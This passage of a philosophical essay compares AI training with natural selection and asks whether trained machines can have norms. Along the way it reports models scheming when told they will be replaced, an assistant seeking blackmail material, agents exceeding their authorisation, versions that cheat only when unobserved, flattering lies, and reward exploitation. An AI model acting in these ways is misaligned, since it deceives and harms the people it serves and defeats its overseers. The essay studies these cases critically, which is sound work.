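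They call the method *inoculation prompting*. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. They attribute this to the description making the bad behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the model's general behaviour less. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applies the same idea to code that works only on the test provided, by adding a request for such code to the training examples.

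The meaning of the added sentence seems to matter. A sentence that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model a new association between a name and a way of answering. A prompt that relied on the association worked only after the model had learned it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method only partly prevents a model from learning to exploit flaws in its reward during reinforcement learning. Some of the effect may come from using any fixed prompt in training and removing it later. Sentences that resemble the prompt can also bring the misbehaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training some of its Claude models.

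These experiments count against the idea that a record of behaviour is enough to learn from. A machine that learned from a record of a burglar's actions might commit burglary, and perhaps other crimes. If each entry began with a note that it showed a criminal at work, the record might influence the machine's general behaviour much less, although the burglar's actions would be the same. But whoever added the note would already have to know that burglary is a crime, and the machine would have to know what criminals are like.

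## Whether trained machines are like evolved organisms

Natural selection produced animals that evaluate their surroundings, although nobody marked their ancestors' actions as right or wrong. Training also strengthens what works and weakens what doesn't, which gives some reason to think that a machine could acquire norms too. How strong that reason is depends on how closely training resembles selection, and on what selection actually gave the animals.

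### Training as a kind of selection

Heylighen compares trained machines with evolved organisms using an idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called learning "selection by consequences". In reinforcement learning, a response that succeeds becomes more likely, just as a useful variant becomes more common when its bearers reproduce. A response that fails becomes rarer and eventually disappears. Heylighen regards this as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution.

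Some learning rules match natural selection exactly. Suppose a program gives answer A 1 per cent of the time and answer B the rest of the time. After each round, it multiplies each answer's weight by its score, which is 1.1 for A and 1 for B. After 50 rounds, A makes up 54 per cent of the program's answers, by the same arithmetic as for the variant that was slightly better at finding food.

Training a large neural network differs somewhat from breeding a population and discarding the losers. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the score, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that improves it. Each part of the network gets its own correction, whereas an animal's death removes its good and bad traits together. But the corrections are only as informative as the score. If a program takes 200 steps to finish a task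 and gets a single score at the end, the simplest methods reinforce all 200 steps, including the useless ones, because the score doesn't show which steps helped. An ancestor's survival likewise doesn't show which of its traits helped.

Filtered trial and error can produce an agent that makes its own evaluations, as it did in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, but it doesn't guarantee that those evaluations are correct.

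Training may also give the parts of a machine functions, if Garson and Papineau are right that selection can do this without copying anything. Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise skin cancer in photographs, and doctors had placed a ruler beside most of the cancerous moles. Training may then strengthen a part of the network that responds to rulers, because detecting them helps identify cancer. If a later photograph shows a ruler beside a harmless mole and the network reports cancer, that part has done one thing training kept it for, detecting rulers, but failed at the other, helping to identify cancer. The bacterium's receptors succeed and fail in the same way when they detect methyl-aspartate, the decoy it can't eat. So training may create standards that no designer wrote down, and these may differ from the ones the designer wanted.

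### Whether anything is at stake for a language model

Heylighen agrees that language models absorb human values from text, but he calls these "acquired preferences" and denies that the models have "inherent values". He thinks values grow out of an organism's need to maintain itself, which a language model lacks. If a data centre lost power, a language model running there would stop without trying to restore the supply. An insult does the model no lasting damage either, because its internal settings stay fixed after training. The only trace is in the record of the conversation, which someone can delete.

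Heylighen seems right about what an ordinary chatbot has to lose, but an agent can value things other than its own survival. A dying woman who makes a will cares what happens to her children after her death, when she can no longer benefit. Heylighen could answer that she cares only because evolution gave her a body and feelings. That may explain her concern, but it doesn't show that concern can't arise in another way. His argument is strongest for someone who already thinks that all norms come from self-maintenance, while someone who accepts selected effects will look at the machine's history instead.

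Heylighen also concludes that we needn't worry about language models wanting to dominate or exterminate people. Natural selection made organisms compete for resources, while people select AI systems for usefulness, which he thinks makes the systems submissive. He is more worried about chatbots that flatter disturbed users and confirm their delusions.

But a model can acquire the products of natural selection from human text. Dearnaley argues in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that a model trained to continue such text will imitate people's self-interest and their wish to survive, along with their other traits. He suspects that this explains why some models scheme when they learn that a newer model will replace them. Heylighen could say that such a model only imitates a drive to survive. That distinction may matter to philosophers, but the people the model deceives are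 harmed either way.

Harmful conduct doesn't require a drive for power either. Heylighen imagines an assistant that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models not to do anything so obviously wrong, but the assistant in his example goes wrong because it is trying to be useful. When an AI agent exceeds what its operators authorised, this may be because its training rewarded finishing tasks and put too little weight on how it finished them. The lack of an evolved appetite for dominance is therefore a poor reason to expect agents to stay within their instructions.

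Heylighen has a more general argument against the fear that a machine would sacrifice people to some trivial goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. This scenario assumes that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*. Heylighen replies that a machine devoted to one goal would have too many plans to consider. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Animals cope with the real world because their values direct their attention to what is relevant, and language models cope because they have learned which continuations people find plausible. He says there is zero probability that a language model would suggest feeding human flesh into a paperclip factory.

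The chess example counts against him. Computers beat the best human players without examining anything like 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, because a good plan is much easier to find than the best one. A chess program needs some way to identify promising moves, but a promising move isn't necessarily a morally decent one. Further training can also change which answers a model is likely to give. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code became more likely to promote anti-human views, although their original training text had presumably made such answers rare.

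### Selection for fitness and what people want

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more pessimistic lesson from evolution. Following the summary by the economist Robin Hanson, Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, we can put their argument like this:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants.
2. People nevertheless came to want ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception, which would have been very hard to predict from how selection worked.
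3. Training likewise favours an AI system that does well during training.
4. Therefore, knowing what a system did well at in training tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances.

A machine that learns from examples of right action might come to value something that merely accompanied right action in those examples. It could then behave well throughout its training and badly afterwards.

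If somebody had bred human beings to have as many descendants as possible, a couple who used contraception would disappoint him, however good their reasons were. An AI developer is in the same position as this breeder, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the couple are making a mistake.

Pope (2023) criticises a related use of the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human history seems to be an example, because civilisation developed in a tiny fraction of the time it took humans to evolve.

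Pope has a different explanation for the speed. People learn a great deal during their lives, but for most of the past nearly all of it was lost when they died, because genes don't record what someone has learned. Pope thinks that billions of times more effort went into this lifetime learning than into selection. Once people could pass on a good deal of their knowledge, it accumulated, and human abilities grew rapidly. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns, so there is no similar loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a sudden leap.

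*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to AI. This is a fair reply to the broader claim in Pope's title. His explanation is also mainly about how fast abilities grow, and a machine that improved slowly could still end up with the wrong goals.

Training uses more information than natural selection does, which gives some reason for hope. Selection provides very little information in each generation, and no human gene could record what went wrong when somebody invented contraception. Training can use feedback on every answer a model gives. If developers discover that a model has an equivalent of contraception, they can add examples of it to the training data and correct the model within days rather than thousands of years. But they have to notice the problem first, which is hard if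 the model has learned to behave well only when people are checking.

### Whether evolution succeeded after all

The pessimistic argument assumes that human evolution is an example of failure, which Cannell disputes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans are an enormous success if evolution's goal is to make copies of genes, and puts their score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Archaeologists also haven't found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing and died out. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that people rarely try to maximise their fitness, because a mind that did so might have been a worse design.

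Some of Cannell's commenters object that he is using the wrong score. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, whether or not the total number grows. One commenter imagines a gene that helps its carriers a little and harms the whole species. To illustrate with numbers, suppose carriers always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's offspring fall by up to 20 per cent as the gene spreads. When the gene is rare, carriers leave 1.05 offspring each and the others leave 1. When everyone carries it, they leave 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 each, and the population shrinks by 16 per cent every generation. Selection favours the gene throughout, even if the species then dies out.

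So the large number of people alive today doesn't show that selection produced agents who pursue what it selected for. By the relative measure, someone who could raise six children and chooses to have one passes up an easy gain. Another commenter points out that people with the most freedom to choose tend to have fewer children.

Cannell replies that his main point holds whichever measure is used. The fear about AI is that training will end in catastrophe, he argues, and on any reasonable measure human evolution hasn't ended in catastrophe for human genes. This usefully corrects the idea that every mismatch is fatal. But the human population grew while people's desires still usually led to children. We would learn more from what happens when people can satisfy all of those desires without having children, which they have only recently become able to do.

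Both sides treat training as something like natural selection. Another post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a neural network), argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals. A breeder has a purpose, watches the results and can change methods.

### Blind and guided selection

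Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection is already acting on AI systems and will make them selfish. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, summarises a reply he wrote with another philosopher, Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the systems vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and the market keeps some and eliminates others.

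Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet most dogs aren't selfish. The conditions can hold whether or not anyone chooses which variants reproduce. Selection is *guided* when someone chooses, and *blind* when no one does and whatever gets copied spreads. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the organism. Boudry and Friederich think that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

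Domesticated animals fall between evolved organisms and trained machines. Biologists count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so Boudry considers them only partly domesticated. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of dogs and sheep for millions of years before anyone bred them, and traces of it remain in dogs that sometimes bite and sheep that struggle against slaughter. Boudry thinks AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. AI systems also have no wild ancestors, although a model trained on human text has absorbed a good deal from humans, who evolved by natural selection.

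Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control, as companies and armies adopt whatever works best. Boudry answers that competition can make products safer if customers want safety, as happened with air travel, and that even hostile governments don't want weapons that turn on their makers. The comparison with airlines is limited, because passengers know about crashes and risk their own lives by flying, whereas an AI system may harm people who never chose to use it.

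The main weakness of guided selection is that a breeder can select only for what he can observe or, as Darwin put it, can act only on "external and visible characters". Suppose a company has 1,000 versions of an assistant, of which 800 are honest, 100 cheat openly and 100 cheat only when nobody is checking. If it discards the open cheats, the hidden cheats rise from 10 per cent of the total to 11 per cent. If cheating also raises a version's score by 10 per cent, and the company copies versions in proportion to their scores, the hidden cheats will make up about 94 per cent after 50 rounds, even though the company guided the selection throughout and didn't want them.

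Boudry does agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which people let superintelligent machines fight for survival and the winners reproduce. He thinks those machines might well evolve a lust for dominance. Heylighen similarly warns about AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favor those that spread best. They might then compete with people for electricity if they needed it to multiply.

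On Heylighen's account of value, machines that had to maintain and reproduce themselves would come closer to having values of their own, because they would have more of what he thinks language models lack. But they would also be the machines he most wants us to avoid building, and they wouldn't necessarily share our norms.

### When the teachers' values are in doubt

Guided selection depends on the values of the people who guide it, and evolutionary debunking arguments may discredit some of those values. Dale and Saad discuss one such argument against the belief that other animals matter less than human beings.

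Dale and Saad present a dilemma for *imitation learning*, in which a machine copies what people do. If the people it copies don't respond properly to debunking arguments, the machine won't learn to either. If we want it to copy people who do, we have to find them, and the experts disagree. The experts' opinions are also often vague about what anyone should do, and may be too few to train a large model.

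Inverse reinforcement learning could make mistaken goals more dangerous, because the machine may pursue them more skilfully than people do. Human feedback is limited by what the people giving it can recognise. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 1,000 human judgements of which of two attempts looked more like one. People can make that judgement without being able to do a backflip themselves. Most people would find it harder to recognise a good response to a debunking argument, and the people giving the feedback may have the bias in question.

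Dale and Saad think that keeping debunking arguments away from the machine for safety's sake would fail, because a capable system could find the arguments on the internet or work them out for itself. If it first met them after training, its values could shift unexpectedly.

Teaching the machine to respond to such arguments carries its own risks. A system that learned to give up prejudice against other species because that prejudice came from our tribal past might also give up the special concern people have for friends and family. It might even apply the argument to its own values, and conclude that it has no reason to trust them because they were chosen by humans, who often influence others for reasons unrelated to the truth. Anyone who is sceptical of evolved norms but trusts trained ones needs to explain why the developers' choices are a better guide to what is right than survival was.

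Dale and Saad don't claim that debunking arguments succeed. They recommend that a machine should err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong change could be catastrophic, while people can later correct a failure to change. They propose a *parliament* of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. As a test, researchers would give the parliament false evidence that our belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any moral truth. They would then ask it to vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, one sensible member could block the killing.

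Such a parliament could protect against an error that only some members make. If each of three members independently had a 10 per cent chance of being misled, all three would be misled together in only 1 case in 1,000. But members that learned from the same human texts would share any bias that nearly all people have. Those are the biases that natural selection is most likely to explain, so the parliament may be least reliable where debunking arguments are most relevant. It is better suited to preventing sudden changes of value than to finding which values are correct.

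### Using evolved preferences as the target

Dearnaley starts from the same origin and proposes making evolved preferences the target. If future AI systems already wanted to help people and asked what "human values" means, he would tell them that it means humans' evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes they prefer. These include individual desires, such as wanting all the money in the bank, and shared moral intuitions that help people live together, such as the sense that the money belongs to someone else. The AI systems would then work out the details using evolutionary psychology, which studies behaviour as a product of selection.

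He offers this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody knows how to calculate that volition, or whether there is only one answer. Scientists can at least study evolved preferences, which already exist.

Human values don't rank every possible outcome. People overwhelmingly prefer a world with human beings in it to one without, but their evolved intuitions may not determine how much freedom to give up for a more cohesive society. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a *partial ordering*. If A is better than both B and C, but B and C aren't ranked against each other, then A, B, C and A, C, B are both acceptable rankings. An AI system could adopt either and still be consistent with human values in Dearnaley's sense.

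Dearnaley avoids Hume's objection by making no claim about what is really right. When he says that people "should" be fair, he means that humans generally judge that way for evolutionary reasons. This makes his proposal much easier to defend than Pyinya's, which treats survival as evidence of right action. But we can't tell from his definition whether to build machines that serve common human preferences. He gives practical reasons for building them, which will probably persuade people who already share those preferences.

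A commenter objects that evolved values conflict with one another and include loyalty to one's own tribe, so deriving values from evolution is likely to lead away from equal concern for everyone. Dearnaley thinks the evolved sense of fairness covers every member of a society, and that trade has now made humanity one society. That may be too hopeful, since trading partners have often gone to war. The commenter also suggests leaving human values out and selecting machines directly for helpfulness, as people can do when breeding animals.

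Dearnaley recognises that some evolved preferences no longer suit us, such as a love of sugar that leads to diabetes. He would have the machines discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and "also were more evolved". Asking what we would want if we knew more brings back much of the proposal he set out to replace. Adding further evolution could make things worse, because it would make people fitter for their surroundings but not necessarily kinder or wiser. Male lions, for example, evolved to kill cubs fathered by other males. If men evolved in the same way, a machine that served their evolved preferences might help them kill their stepchildren.

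### Knowing what people count as right

A machine that met Dearnaley's target perfectly would know what people count as right, but it might not have a norm of its own. It might have one in some of the three senses of having a norm and not in others.

A household robot might be trained on thousands of examples of good manners, so that it leaves the last portion of food for somebody else and can explain why. A standard applies to its behaviour because its owners and developers have one. Its training may also have given its parts functions that could conflict with the owners' standard. If the people who scored its behaviour liked compliments, some part of the robot may have the function of pleasing them. A flattering lie would then meet the standard that training created, even though it violates the owners' standard.

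It is harder to tell whether the robot has an inner state that evaluates its situation. A score that people award during training is outside the robot and may disappear once the robot is at work. But some reinforcement learning systems learn to estimate how much reward to expect from their present situation and use the estimate to choose what to do. This estimate is at least as good a candidate for an evaluating state as CheA activity in a bacterium, and a system can have one without having anything to lose. To establish that the robot has such a state, we would have to find a state inside it that varies with how well things are going, then alter that state and see whether the robot's choices change as expected. Asking the robot wouldn't be enough, since it may have learned what to say from people.

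To have a norm in the most demanding sense, the robot would have to treat leaving the food as something it ought to do, not just as something people expect or reward. It would need to distinguish the rule from its owners' wishes, apply it to itself when breaking it would bring a better score, and be able to conclude that some of its training examples were wrong. Good manners in familiar situations are weak evidence of any of this. If its trainers began to reward it for taking the last portion, more training would probably change its behaviour, and it might explain the new rule as fluently as the old one. Parents can also change a child's manners by rewarding her, but she may later tell them that they taught her the wrong thing and give reasons they hadn't taught her.
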